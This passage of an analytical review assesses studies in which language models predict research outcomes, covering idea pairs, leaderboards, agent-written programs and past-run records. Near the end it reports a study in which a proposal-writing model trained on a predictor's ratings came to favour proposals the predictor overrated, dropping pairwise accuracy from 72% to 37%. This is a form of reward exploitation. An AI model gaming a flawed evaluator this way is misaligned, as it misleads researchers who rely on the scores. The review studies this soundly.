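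The method probably makes the system look more robust than it is, because the second group contains every pair where the answer was no, including pairs where the two ideas don't differ on the feature. A preference for the feature can't cause errors on those pairs, so the system's accuracy is likely below 68.5% on the pairs where the losing idea has more of the feature.

Second, Wen and colleagues discarded every hypothesis whose feature favored the winner in more than 75% of pairs or fewer than 25%, presumably to keep both groups large enough to compare. But a feature that favors the winner in 80% of pairs would, on its own, predict the winner more accurately than the system does. Such features would be the most effective shortcuts for a model to learn, and this part of the study left them out. Recency may be one such feature, but the study tested it separately.

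### Many weak cues at once

These tests each check one feature at a time, but a model can combine features. Suppose 25 unrelated features each favor the winner in 57.5% of pairs, and a model picks the idea favored by more of them. The model would be right on about 78% of pairs. If researchers then split the pairs by any one feature, the model would score about 83% where that feature favors the winner and 71% where it favors the loser.

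These figures are close to the real averages of 81.3% and 68.5%, and all 25 features would clear the 62% threshold. Yet the imaginary model only counts features and does not assess whether a method will work.

Real features overlap, so 25 of them would contain less information than 25 unrelated ones. Nothing here shows that the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 combines many small shortcuts, but the 289 tests would look much the same if it did. They are therefore good evidence against reliance on one large shortcut, but weak evidence against reliance on many small ones.

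### Tests on the leaderboard pairs

Mule and colleagues ran similar checks on their trained versions of Qwen3 and published the accuracy for every group. They used two variants of reinforcement learning (RL), DAPO and Dr. GRPO.

| How they trained Qwen3 | Newer won (482 pairs) | Older won (185) | Same year (202) | Longer won (451) | Shorter won (413) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.9% | 69.7% | 65.4% | 78.5% | 75.8% |
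| RL only (DAPO) | 77.6% | 73.0% | 60.9% | 78.7% | 66.3% |
| Explanations from papers, then DAPO | 78.2% | 60.5% | 64.9% | 77.4% | 64.7% |
| Explanations from papers, then Dr. GRPO | 76.1% | 73.0% | 58.4% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5's reasoning, then DAPO | 71.6% | 78.9% | 53.5% | 72.7% | 64.9% |

The label-trained model relies partly on age. It scores 15 points lower when the older idea won than when the newer one did, a gap too large to be luck with groups of this size. But it still gets 69.7% of the 185 pairs where the older idea won, while a model that only picked the newer idea would get 0%. It also gets 65.4% of the same-year pairs, where the year is no help. If the newer idea had won in half of the pairs from different years, the model would score about 77% on them, while always picking the newer idea would fall to 50%.

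The abstract describes the models as robust to "surface-level heuristics", but the appendix reports a statistically significant recency bias for four of the five. For two of those four, the result is misleading because Mule and colleagues compare pairs where the newer idea won with all other pairs, including those from the same year. Same-year pairs are difficult for nearly every model, perhaps because ideas from the same year are more alike. For the model trained only with RL, the reported gap is 10.9 points, but it falls to 4.6, which could be chance, when the comparison includes only pairs where the older idea won. For the Dr. GRPO model, the gap falls from 10.7 points to 3.1.

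In the main text, they say that every model except the one trained only with RL shows high recency bias on the easiest pairs, those with the widest difference in scores. The label-trained model scores 89.0% on easy pairs where the newer idea won and 58.3% where the older one did. But older ideas won only 12 easy pairs, and the model got 7 of them right, so two more correct answers would have raised 58.3% to 75%. The hard pairs are better evidence of the bias because older ideas won 106 of them. On those pairs, the model scores 79.6% where the newer idea won and 62.3% where the older one did.

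It isn't clear why Wen and colleagues found no such sensitivity. They used a different model and different pairs, and entries on a leaderboard can be many years apart, which would make age a more useful guide.

Length affected only some of the models. The label-trained model's accuracy differed by 2.7 points between pairs where the longer idea won and pairs where the shorter one did, which is well within chance. For the model trained only with RL, the difference was 12 points overall and 20 on hard pairs, where it scored 79.1% if the longer idea won and 59.2% if the shorter one did. It is unlikely to have learned this from the training pairs, since the longer idea won only 52% of them. Mule and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model only for right or wrong answers can reinforce a preference for length, while training on balanced labels prevents it. But both kinds of training used pairs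 from the same balanced set, so balance alone can't explain the difference. Qwen3 may have already tended to pick longer descriptions, and RL may have left that tendency in place because it builds on the model's own responses.

To test whether the models relied on wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the winning idea in each pair with different sentences but the same technical details. No model's accuracy changed significantly, and the label-trained model went from 77.1% to 80.4%. The models are therefore unlikely to depend on particular phrases, but they could still use any clues to an idea's age or size in the technical details.

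Mule and colleagues' best evidence concerns the order in which the two ideas are presented. Each training pair appeared in both orders, so position could not help predict the winner, and all the fully trained Qwen3 models chose the same idea in both orders on more than 85% of the test pairs. Position bias partly returned on unfamiliar material, with the label-trained model's consistency dropping from 91% to 80% when it ranked ideas from leaderboards outside NLP.

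### When a cue is fair evidence

Mule and colleagues defend the recency bias. They argue that newer methods do tend to beat older ones on competitive benchmarks, so a model that favors newer methods has learned something true about research.

This is a reasonable argument, and it shows why a gap of zero isn't always the goal. Suppose the newer idea wins 70% of the time, so the odds in its favor are 7 to 3. If the two descriptions contain a detail that is twice as likely to appear when the older idea wins, the odds shrink to 7 to 6, and the newer idea is still the better guess. Someone who reasons like this will do worse on pairs where the older idea won, as a model with a recency bias does, but will be right more often overall than someone who ignores age.

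The published record exaggerates how much better new methods are. Ebiele and colleagues give the example of tabular data, for which researchers had proposed specialized deep learning methods. Later comparisons found that older methods based on decision trees did better, even on the datasets from the papers that had introduced the deep learning methods. A predictor trained on those papers would learn that the new methods win. It would score well on a test set built from similar papers but mislead someone choosing a method for tabular data.

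How useful novelty is as a cue also depends on the decision being made. It doesn't help a laboratory choose among five of its own proposals, because all five are new. It could mislead a research agent deciding whether to try a change, because nobody has filtered the agent's ideas for success. When Bansal and colleagues asked Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, for changes that would improve a working program, only 52% of the changes it suggested did so. A predictor that had learned to favor whatever is new would approve nearly all of them.

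Recency seems a legitimate cue for predicting leaderboard results but a poor one for choosing which experiments to run. Length is harder to defend for either purpose. Specialization could be a legitimate cue or a superficial one, since a method designed for one kind of data may perform better on a benchmark of that kind.

Wen and colleagues say in their abstract that they verified the system doesn't exploit superficial features like complexity. Their results better support the more cautious statement in their limitations section that, despite their tests, "we cannot rule out the possible reliance on spurious features".

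### The missing controls

Comparing only equally new ideas would remove the advantage of new methods. The conference pairs published within three months of each other and the same-year leaderboard pairs come close to this. However, they are only subsets of existing test sets, and machine learning moves fast enough that one idea can be noticeably older than another from the same year. The fine-tuned Qwen3's 65.4% on the same-year pairs is still the most useful figure available, because it is clearly above 50% and well below the headline 77.1%.

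Foster and colleagues use 1,000 pairs in which both candidates are new proposals that one research agent wrote from the same starting point, so neither can be a familiar baseline. They also removed near-ties. But each candidate comes with finished code, so this is a test on programs rather than described ideas. The labels are also biased toward candidates that did well early, because the agent spent more effort on them and a candidate wins if it or any of its descendants reached the higher score.

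Another approach is to collect changes that researchers expect to fail. Bansal and colleagues told language models to write half of their changes to improve the score and half to worsen it, while making the harmful ones look like good-faith proposals. A predictor then can't succeed by always predicting an improvement, but it might guess whether each change was meant to help or harm. Changes meant to help did so 88% of the time when written by Claude Fable 5.1 and 62% when written by GPT-6 Astra. Changes meant to harm raised the score 15% of the time for both models and 27% for Kimi K3. A predictor that knew only the intention could get the direction right in up to 74% of cases. The best predictor they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, got 82%, and the worst got 69%. They don't report a baseline that uses intention alone, so it is unclear how much of the 82% comes from detecting intention.

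Telling a predictor to ignore superficial cues is easier than running a control, but it doesn't show whether the predictor still uses them. Lin and colleagues, for example, instruct their predictor not to infer results from the labels or order of experiments, or from missing information.

The most informative missing control is a classifier given only the superficial cues. Researchers routinely use such controls in a related field, the detection of machine-written text. For instance, *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, a 2026 study of detection benchmarks, fitted a simple statistical model to 27 features that ignore what the words are, such as sentence length and the rate of punctuation marks. The model's score estimates how well a detector could do without reading the text. Document length, often the first cue people suspect, was usable in only two of the collections,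 which is a reason to test more than the obvious cues.

For idea pairs, the features could be the differences between the two descriptions in length, number of equations, apparent age, size of the model involved and degree of specialization. The classifier would learn a weight for each feature from the training pairs, then predict the winners in the test set. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's 77% would be weak evidence of judgment if this classifier scored 75%, but a score of 58% would mostly remove the worry that GPT-4.1 relies on many weak cues.

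No published study appears to have checked whether a predictor relies on superficial cues when comparing pairs of ideas. The closest checks are for programs. Zheng and colleagues tried a rule based on complexity, and *MLE-World* compared its trained predictor with three methods that only copy past records: the most common outcome for the task, the outcome of the most similar program, and the outcome of the program that the new one had modified. The trained predictor did better than all three. The same kind of check would take little work for research ideas, because it needs no new experiments and Mule and colleagues have already released their pairs.

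## Trying the predictor on unpublished and unfamiliar ideas

People planning research will ask a predictor about ideas that nobody has run. Published pairs are only a rough substitute, since the model may have seen the results and most of the ideas worked. Running a batch of unpublished ideas and keeping every result avoids both problems. Wen and colleagues tested their system on a small batch of this kind. Mule and colleagues tested whether their models still worked in other fields and on pairs that another team had collected.

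### Thirty-five unpublished ideas

The unpublished ideas came from Si and colleagues, who had paid researchers to implement randomly assigned ideas. Wen and colleagues used 35 of them, about half written by a language model agent and the rest by human experts. All are new ways of prompting a language model, for example to reduce social bias or improve factual accuracy. Of the 66 people who signed up to implement an idea, 23 didn't finish, but only one stopped because of the idea itself, which was too vague to implement. Whether an idea worked therefore had little effect on whether it was included in the predictor's test.

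Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the baseline from its own project and excluded ties, leaving 33 pairs. Their fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with retrieval got 21 of them right (63.6%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 47% to 78%). Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time (two-sided p = 0.16). A system with a true accuracy of 77%, the score on published pairs, would get 21 or fewer right about 6% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with guessing and, just barely, with accuracy as high as on published pairs.

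Thirty-three pairs are too few to support the paper's conclusion that the system generalizes to completely new ideas. If the true accuracy is 63.6%, a test would need just over 100 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from random guessing. At roughly $2,700 per idea, that would cost about $280,000, excluding compute.

### What a fixed guess would score

Each of the 33 pairs compares a new idea with a baseline, so a predictor could always pick the new idea, or always pick the baseline, without reading either. If the new idea won *k* of the 33 pairs, these strategies get *k* and 33 − *k* right. The system got 21 right, which beats both strategies only if *k* is from 13 to 20.

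Wen and colleagues don't report *k*. Si and colleagues' reviewers rated the finished projects, on average, between mixed and on par with the baselines, so the new ideas may have won only about half their comparisons. The share could be higher, because even a tiny margin counts as a win and some of the baselines were weak. One reviewer complained that a project compared its method only with "the simplest baselines".

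If the new ideas won 16 or 17 pairs, the system's 21 correct predictions are a modest sign of skill. If they won 21 or more, a system that had learned only to favor new methods would have done at least as well by always picking the new idea. Si and colleagues have released their data, so someone could count the wins without running any experiments.

Another weakness is that Wen and colleagues extracted the descriptions from papers the researchers wrote after finishing their experiments. The descriptions were supposed to leave out results, but a researcher who knows which part of a method helped may describe that part more fully. The original proposals would be a cleaner input and would fit the finished projects well, since the researchers changed about three experimental details per project and left the proposed methods alone.

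The test also doesn't cover a choice between two new ideas, because two ideas can form a pair only if someone has run both on the same benchmark, and these projects were spread over seven topics with different datasets. The 33 pairs can no longer serve as an unpublished test for newer models, because the data is now public and several participants have turned their projects into papers.

### Leaderboards from other fields

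Mule and colleagues trained their models almost entirely on NLP, then tested them on 705 pairs from 46 leaderboards in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. They also tested the models on the conference pairs that Wen and colleagues built. They did not train the models further for either test.

| Model | NLP leaderboards, strict | Other fields, strict | Other fields, averaged | Conference pairs, strict |
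|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 20.1% | 3.6% | 51% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3, labels only | 77.1% | 45.7% | 56% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3, RL only (DAPO) | 72.7% | 46.0% | 57% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3, explanations from papers, then DAPO | 71.4% | 48.4% | 60% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3, explanations from papers, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 49.1% | 59% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3, GPT-5's reasoning, then DAPO | 68.9% | 41.1% | 55% | 56.5% |
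| Llama 3.1 8B, labels only | 56.5% | 31.2% | – | 41.9% |
| GPT-5, high | 61.1% | 46.0% | 54% | – |

The averaged figures are estimates based on each model's consistency when it ranked the ideas on the same leaderboards. That consistency was between 72% and 83% for the trained Qwen3 models and GPT-5.

The trained Qwen3 models average 55% to 60% accuracy outside NLP. That is slightly better than chance, but the advantage is uncertain because the 705 pairs come from only 46 leaderboards.

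The label-trained Qwen3's average accuracy fell from 80% on NLP to 56% elsewhere. Part of this drop comes from near-ties, which the first test removed and the second kept. If scores followed a bell curve, 43% of the pairs would be near-ties, and a model that guessed on those and kept its 80% accuracy on the rest would still score 67%. GPT-5, which had no special training for either set, lost 12 points between them, compared with Qwen3's 24. About half of Qwen3's drop therefore seems to be a loss of something it had learned from the NLP pairs.

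The predictor probably did worse partly because it could no longer rely on knowledge of what wins on particular NLP leaderboards. It may also have been unable to use age as a cue, because the entries in the second test all date from 2024 or later. Testing it on pairs from other fields that cover a longer period would show how much of the drop comes from the change of field and how much from the missing age gap.

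On the 52 pairs in which every paper dates from 2025, the best trained model got 30 right. GPT-5 got 25 right at its highest reasoning setting and 27 at its medium setting, so a difference of a few pairs means little here. These results are weak evidence that fine-tuning, rather than memorization, produced the gains, although Mule and colleagues present the 30 to 25 comparison as confirmation.

### Pairs that another team built

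The models did much better on the conference pairs. The best, the Qwen3 model trained with Dr. GRPO, scored 67.5% without retrieval or training on any pairs from that source. Mule and colleagues compare this with GPT-4.1's 51.4% before fine-tuning and stress that their model is far smaller.

The more relevant comparison is with the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which scored 77.0%, almost 10 points higher. The two models were tested on slightly different versions of the test set, 1,750 pairs for Qwen3 and 1,585 for GPT-4.1, but this can't explain the whole gap. Even if the smaller set is part of the larger one and Qwen3 got all 165 extra pairs wrong, its roughly 1,181 correct answers would give it a score of only 74.5% on the rest. GPT-4.1 also had retrieved papers and 6,000 training pairs from the same kind of source, so it isn't clear how much of its lead comes from its size.

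The conference pairs cover computer vision and robotics as well as NLP, so unfamiliar fields alone can't explain the poor results on the 705 leaderboard pairs. The age of the ideas could explain the difference, since a preference for newer ideas helps when a paper's own method is compared with an older baseline. The conference labels are also less noisy.

Memorization could have helped Qwen3, but Llama 3.1's training data ends before the new idea in any of the conference pairs came out. Training on labels raised Llama's strict score on these pairs from 12.8% to 41.9%, so memorized results can't fully explain why that training carries over. But there is no figure for consistency, so the improvement could come largely from more consistent answers.

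The evidence that reasoning helps a predictor transfer is mixed. Mule and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason learn something more robust than models trained on labels, and the Dr. GRPO model scored highest in both transfer tests. But the DAPO model, which started from the same written explanations, scored below label training on the conference pairs. Outside NLP, more than half of the Dr. GRPO model's lead over label training comes from the 51 pairs where the chosen metric and the leaderboard's ranking disagree.

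### Carrying over records instead of training

Wang and colleagues took a different approach to unfamiliar settings by putting records of past experiments in Claude Opus 5's prompt. They used five small language models with different training recipes. For each model, Opus predicted the gains from 71 interventions using 244 records, all from the other four models. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains rose from 0.63 without the records to 0.73 with them, and the correlation rose for all five models.

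A simpler method, which predicts a change's gain from the most similar past changes, reached only 0.36 with the same records. One of its mistakes shows why transfer is hard. Muon, which updates a model's weights during training, had mostly helped in the other recipes, so the simpler method predicted that a Muon variant would improve the Nanochat recipe by 0.018 bits per byte (a measure of text-prediction error). Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Even without the records, Opus had predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

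The records improved the ranking more than they improved the predicted sizes, whose average error fell by only about 7%. All five targets were small language models trained from scratch, so this was a much smaller change of setting than going from text to molecules. In separate tests with records from the target setting itself, rank correlation rose by an average of 0.27 instead of 0.10. For someone entering a new area, a few dozen experiments in that area may help more than a large archive from elsewhere, though the two tests used different sets of interventions.

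### Recording the prediction before the experiment

No published study appears to have recorded predictions for a batch of described research ideas and then had people implement every idea. The nearest work concerns experiments that language models propose for themselves. In that setting, Lin and colleagues found that the pairwise accuracy of a predictor with a fixed set of records fell from 72% to 37% as training changed the proposals it judged. Accuracy could fall in the same way if, as Wen and colleagues suggest, their system's predictions were used to reward an idea-generating model.

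Economics offers a better design to copy. Many economists register a study's plan before they have its results, and *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used language models to forecast effects from those plans. The forecasts did substantially better than simple benchmarks that predicted no effect or the average effect in other papers. Because the plans predate the results, their wording can't reflect the outcome. Vivalt also scored the forecasts only against results released after the models' cut-offs. The design still leaves out studies that never report a result.

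Machine learning researchers could avoid that last problem by running every registered idea, as Si and colleagues nearly did. Their study had written proposals, random assignment and a registered plan, but no model had predicted the results at the start. Several proposals would also need to share a benchmark, so that the predictor has to choose between new ideas.

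## Predicting the results of experiments that research agents propose

Published papers are a biased test of prediction because most of the ideas in them worked and newer models may have been trained on the results. In 2026, several groups turned to experiments that language models write and computers run automatically. A research agent can produce hundreds of programs or training changes, and researchers can record every score, including the bad ones. The predictor is usually given the code as well, which contains far more detail about each experiment than a summary would.

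The studies differ in which failures they include in their data. Zheng and colleagues keep programs that ran but scored badly and discard those that crashed. Bansal and colleagues drop 19 of their 288 ideas because the run failed or a model gave no usable prediction. In *MLE-World*, crashes make up more than half of the data, and predicting them is part of the task.

### Choosing between two programs

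Zheng and colleagues took their programs from two research agents, AIDE and AutoMind, which had worked on 26 past competition tasks such as predicting taxi fares or identifying the author of a horror story. The agents wrote 1,329 programs that ran to completion. The researchers removed duplicates, limited the number of programs that used the most common methods, and paired each of the remaining 895 programs with others from the same task. After they dropped ambiguous pairs, 18,438 comparisons remained. A single program can appear in 49 of these, so the test holds much less independent information than 18,438 unrelated comparisons would.

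Without any training for the task, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program in 61.5% of pairs when it reasoned before answering, and GPT-5.1 did so in 58.8%. Always choosing the more complex program, as rated by a language model, would have scored 50.8%, so complexity was not a useful shortcut. DeepSeek scored 60.4% on pairs from the same agent run and 61.7% on pairs from different runs, so the models did not succeed by recognising rough early drafts.

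The model's 61.5% accuracy looks better when compared with that of validation scores from finished runs. Competition programs usually compute a validation score on data held back from training, and an agent relies on this score because it can't see the final test. Choosing the program with the better validation score picked the true winner only 72.2% of the time. The model made its predictions in seconds, and their accuracy was about halfway between that of guessing and that of validation scores, which take hours to get.

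Reasoning improved accuracy more than model size did. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 61.3% to 55.9% on a smaller set of pairs when it had to answer without reasoning first. Within Alibaba's Qwen family, accuracy improved little beyond 30 billion parameters, even in a model with about a trillion.

### Whether the model uses the data

A model could reach 61.5% by recognising good code, without considering whether a method suits the data. Zheng and colleagues tested this by changing the information they gave the model about the dataset. For the full version, GPT-5.1 wrote a script to summarise the data, a person checked that the script had run properly, and GPT-5.1 wrote a report from the output. For the control, the researchers gave the model the programs with unrelated context. They used the full set of pairs.

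| What the model saw besides the two programs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Task description only | 56.7% |
| Task description and irrelevant context | 56.8% |
| Task description and raw statistics | 59.0% |
| Task description and written report | 61.3% |

The irrelevant context made no difference, so the improvement must have come from the information about the data in the correct report, not from the longer prompt. But the model was already 6.7 points above chance without any report, and the correct report added only 4.6 points.

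The researchers conclude from the last two rows that language models understand data better in words than in numbers. They may be right, but the written report also contains GPT-5.1's opinions, such as a recommendation to use a more suitable metric for a dataset with few positive cases. Some of the last 2.3 points could come from such advice.

### Picking the best of several programs

An agent often has more than two candidates. When Zheng and colleagues asked DeepSeek to rank three programs, it put the best one first 43.4% of the time. This fell to 35.0% with four programs and 31.1% with five. They conclude that the model "lacks global discrimination capability".

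This seems too harsh, because picking the best of five programs is harder than picking the better of two. Random guessing finds the best of five only 20% of the time. If predictions and scores both followed bell curves, a perfectly consistent ranker that got 61.3% of pairs right would find the best of five about a third of the time, and DeepSeek did slightly worse. Its rank correlation with the true order was low, but it stayed between 0.22 and 0.25 whatever the length of the list.

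### Predicting the size of a change

Bansal and colleagues asked for a number. For each of eight past competitions, they started with a program that would place near the middle of the leaderboard. A language model proposed four changes to it, then two further changes to each of the four resulting programs, which makes 12 ideas. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each did this for every competition:

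8 competitions × 3 models × 12 ideas = 288 ideas.

Half of the prompts asked for plausible changes that would make the score a few percent worse, without bugs or absurd settings. If most of the ideas had been good, a predictor could have done well by usually predicting improvement.

The models that proposed experiments sometimes mispredicted the results. GPT-6 Astra proposed much stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) for a program that identifies dog breeds, and predicted that this would lower the score. Claude Opus 5.5, the predictor, forecast a drop of 1.29 standard deviations. The score instead rose by one standard deviation.

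Five models then predicted the score after each change, given the competition, the current program and its score, the proposed change, and the edited lines of code. Because a difference of 0.01 can be large on one metric and small on another, the researchers divided every change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the real score changes on that task. If σ is 0.01, an improvement of 0.02 counts as +2σ.

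| Predictor | R² | Slope | Right direction | Average real change per 1σ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62σ |

R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and real changes. An R² of 0.49 means that Opus 5.5's predictions account for 49% of the variance in the results, after a linear fit corrects any general tendency to predict too much or too little. The best model therefore predicted the results fairly well, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did much worse. The models differ more than their accuracy on direction suggests, partly because guessing whether an idea was meant to help or harm would be enough to get the direction right up to 74% of the time.

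### Are the predictions too small?

Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimate large changes. Their evidence is the slope, which is how much the predicted change grows when the real change grows by 1σ. Opus 5.5's slope is 0.61, so for ideas that moved the score by 2σ, it predicted a change of about 1.2σ on average.

Scaling the predictions up to match the spread of the results would be a mistake. A sensible forecaster who is unsure will stay closer to the average than the results do, because some of the most extreme results have causes nobody could foresee. A forecaster whose numbers were right on average and whose R² was 0.49 would also have a slope of 0.49, and Opus 5.5's slope is steeper.

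Someone using the model knows the prediction and wants to know the result, so the useful slope runs the other way:

average real change per 1σ predicted = R² / slope = 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80.

This gives the table's last column, which isn't in the paper. When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1σ, the real improvement averaged about 0.8σ. Kimi K3's predictions had to be reduced by more than a third to match the real improvements on average. The models miss many of the largest effects, but the gains they predict are on the whole too big.

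In one competition, the task is to predict which requests for a free pizza on Reddit succeeded. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that records whether the giver's name is known. The name is presumably known mainly when somebody gave a pizza, so the column nearly reveals the answer. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ and Kimi K3 predicted a loss of 0.54σ. The actual result was a gain of 2.75σ. On another task, Opus 5.5 correctly predicted that softening the training labels would hurt a leaf classifier, but it underestimated the loss, predicting 0.31σ when the actual loss was 1.16σ.

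### How much depends on the task and the run

Opus 5.5's R² ranged from 0.39 on dog breeds to 0.94 on classifying toxic comments, and the two image tasks were the hardest for it. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 on leaves to 0.81 on a set of tabular data. With only about 34 ideas per task, a few large changes can dominate R², so the exact figures are uncertain. It is still hard to tell in advance on which new tasks a model's predictions would be reliable.

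Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so part of every measured change may be due to chance. Without repeated runs, nobody knows how high a perfect predictor would score. Many changes were smaller than 0.25σ, and even the direction of changes that small may depend on how the data was split.

They did check another source of variation, the person or model that writes the code. In a separate test on three tasks, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 implemented the same 66 ideas. Their results were within 0.25σ of each other for 58 of the ideas, and identical for 25. The larger differences came mostly from vague ideas, such as adding unspecified extra data, and from runs in which one model had imposed its own time limit and stopped training early. This is encouraging for judging ideas before the code exists, but the test covered single, precisely described changes, and a new research method leaves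 much more for the implementer to decide.

More reasoning raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 at the lowest setting to 0.49 at the highest, and raised the R² of the other two strong models by about 0.10. It hardly changed the R² of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The researchers also looked for signs that models favor their own ideas and found none.

### Supplying the results of past experiments

Bansal and colleagues tested what a model can predict about a new task before anyone has run experiments on it. Wang and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions improve when it sees the results of other changes, using 2,653 records from nine research settings that range from training small language models to making a finished model run faster. Each record describes the setting, one concrete change and the resulting gain.

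In five of the settings, Claude Opus 5 received some of the records in its prompt and predicted the gains from changes it hadn't seen. The baselines were Opus 5 without records and ridge regression, a simple statistical method that gives each feature of a change a weight. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than random.

| Setting | Past records | Opus 5 alone | Ridge regression with records | Opus 5 with records |
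|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small text model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion text model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a model mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Making a model run faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Average | | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

(A diffusion model fills in hidden words over several passes instead of writing from left to right.)

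Without records, Opus 5 ranked changes less well on average than ridge regression did with records of a few hundred local results. When given the same records, Opus 5 did better than ridge regression in every setting, so it was getting more out of them than simple averages. Even 34 reinforcement learning records helped.

Predictions of how the changes would rank improved more reliably than predictions of the size of their effects. For the small text model, the average error in predicted size fell from 0.029 to 0.020 bits per byte. That is still about four times the standard deviation between repeated runs of the unchanged recipe, which was about 0.005. A predictor like this can distinguish a large gain from a large loss, but a predicted gain of 0.01 is only half the average error, so it is weak evidence that a change will help.

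The error in predicting a finished model's speed fell from 13.2 tokens per second to 1.3. Much of the original error could have come from not predicting that a few configurations would fail a quality check, because those configurations count as producing no tokens. Ridge regression's results fit this explanation, since it ranked the changes fairly well but still had an error of 12.7.

### Records against better models and longer reasoning

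Wang and colleagues also tested whether records help more than a better model or more reasoning. They tried 13 language models on the small text model from the first row of the table. The rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records did slightly better than the strongest without. Raising Opus 5's reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89.

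These differences are large, but they come from the setting where Opus 5 with records ranked changes most accurately. In that setting, a method that copies the results of the most similar past changes scored 0.78, higher than the weakest language model with the same records. On reinforcement learning, that method scored only 0.29. Records would probably have a smaller advantage over a better model in settings where past changes predict new ones less well.

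Records from other settings help less. In the test described in the previous section, they raised rank correlation by 0.10 on average. For two of the five small language models, the 95% interval for the gain includes zero, and for one of those two, the error in the predicted sizes became slightly larger.

The Muon example from the previous section shows one reason. Muon is an optimizer, a rule for updating a model's weights. It had mostly helped other models, but a variant of it hurt NanoChat, which already used Muon.

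Lin and colleagues found a similar split with an optimizer of the same general type. It improved every Qwen3 proposal that used it and 93% of those for OLMo-3, but made NanoChat worse by 0.044 on average. Their predictor, GPT-6 Sol with past records in its prompt, rated the change favorably for Qwen3 and OLMo-3 and unfavorably for NanoChat. A list of techniques that usually work would have been wrong about NanoChat in both cases.

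### Training a small model on half a million runs

Records can also be used to train a model. For *MLE-World*, Ko and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 497,056 programs that agents had written for 17 competition tasks. Of these programs, 41% had run without errors, 52% had crashed and 7% had run out of time. The model's input is a program, a summary of the data, the list of installed software and the time limit. It predicts the type of error, if any, then the text the program will print and the program's validation score.

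The researchers tested it on 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks. They compared it with two larger models that had no such training and with simple rules that copy past records.

| Predictor | Printed output matches | Type of error correct | Validation score within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 4-billion-parameter model | 77.9% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, untrained | 41.1% | 57.2% | 18.6% |
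| Copy the most similar program | 28.0% | 41.1% | 55.6% |
| Most common result for the task | – | 34.2% | 55.2% |

DeepSeek could score only 18.6% and still have some ability to tell good programs from bad ones, because it wasn't told what scores are normal on each task. A rule that always predicts a task's usual score gets 55.2%. The trained model's 23-point lead over that rule better measures what it learned about individual programs. But a prediction within 5% may not show which of two good programs is better, because their scores can differ by less than that.

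The trained model predicted every syntax error, since these are visible in the code. It was weakest on programs that ran out of time, because it had to estimate the running time from the size of the program's model and data. Predictions with higher stated confidence were right more often.

Training on the same tasks explains a large part of the result. On three tasks left out of training, the fine-tuned model's match with the printed output fell to 53.3%, against 42.1% for DeepSeek with reasoning. Fine-tuning on logged runs still helped on new tasks, but by 11 points instead of 37. The two models without fine-tuning were not the strongest available in 2026, so the test doesn't show that a small fine-tuned model would beat Opus 5.5.

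### Accuracy falls when the proposals change

Lin and colleagues tested how well GPT-6 Sol ranks proposals when they differ from those in past records. They trained a proposal-writing model on the gains that GPT-6 Sol predicted. At several points during training, they took four of the model's proposals for each of 60 unfamiliar research situations, ran all the proposed experiments, and checked how often GPT-6 Sol had put two proposals in the right order.

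As mentioned earlier, the predictor's accuracy fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than guessing. This happened with a fixed set of 100 records. Training makes the model repeat whatever the predictor rates highly, including proposals the predictor overrates, so overrated proposals become more common among those it has to judge. When the researchers periodically ran some of the highest-rated proposals and added the results to the records, accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%.

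The two models in that comparison had learned to propose different things, so to isolate the effect of the records, the researchers also had GPT-6 Sol judge identical proposals with each set. Late in training, it got 61% of pairs right with the updated records and 46% with the original ones.

A few new results can be enough to correct the predictor. One change to NanoChat altered how much text the model processes before each weight update. The original records had no examples of this change, and the predictor gave it a reward of about +0.7 to +1.25 when the actual reward was −1.46. The first update to the records added seven proposals with the change, five of which had made the model worse, and the predicted reward then fell to −1.66.

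### Predicting the rest of a run

Zhao and colleagues test forecasts made after an experiment has begun, which require less foresight. For each of 682 real training runs, the predictor gets the first 20% of the run's curve, along with its settings, description and code, and forecasts the rest. The skill score is 0 for a forecast that repeats the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 on the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, while the best method that only extends the curve scored 0.62. The description of the experiment adds little when the curve's direction is already clear. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best curve-only method scored 0.13. Past results helped here too, as adding the full curves of three related runs cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39% on a set of loss curves.

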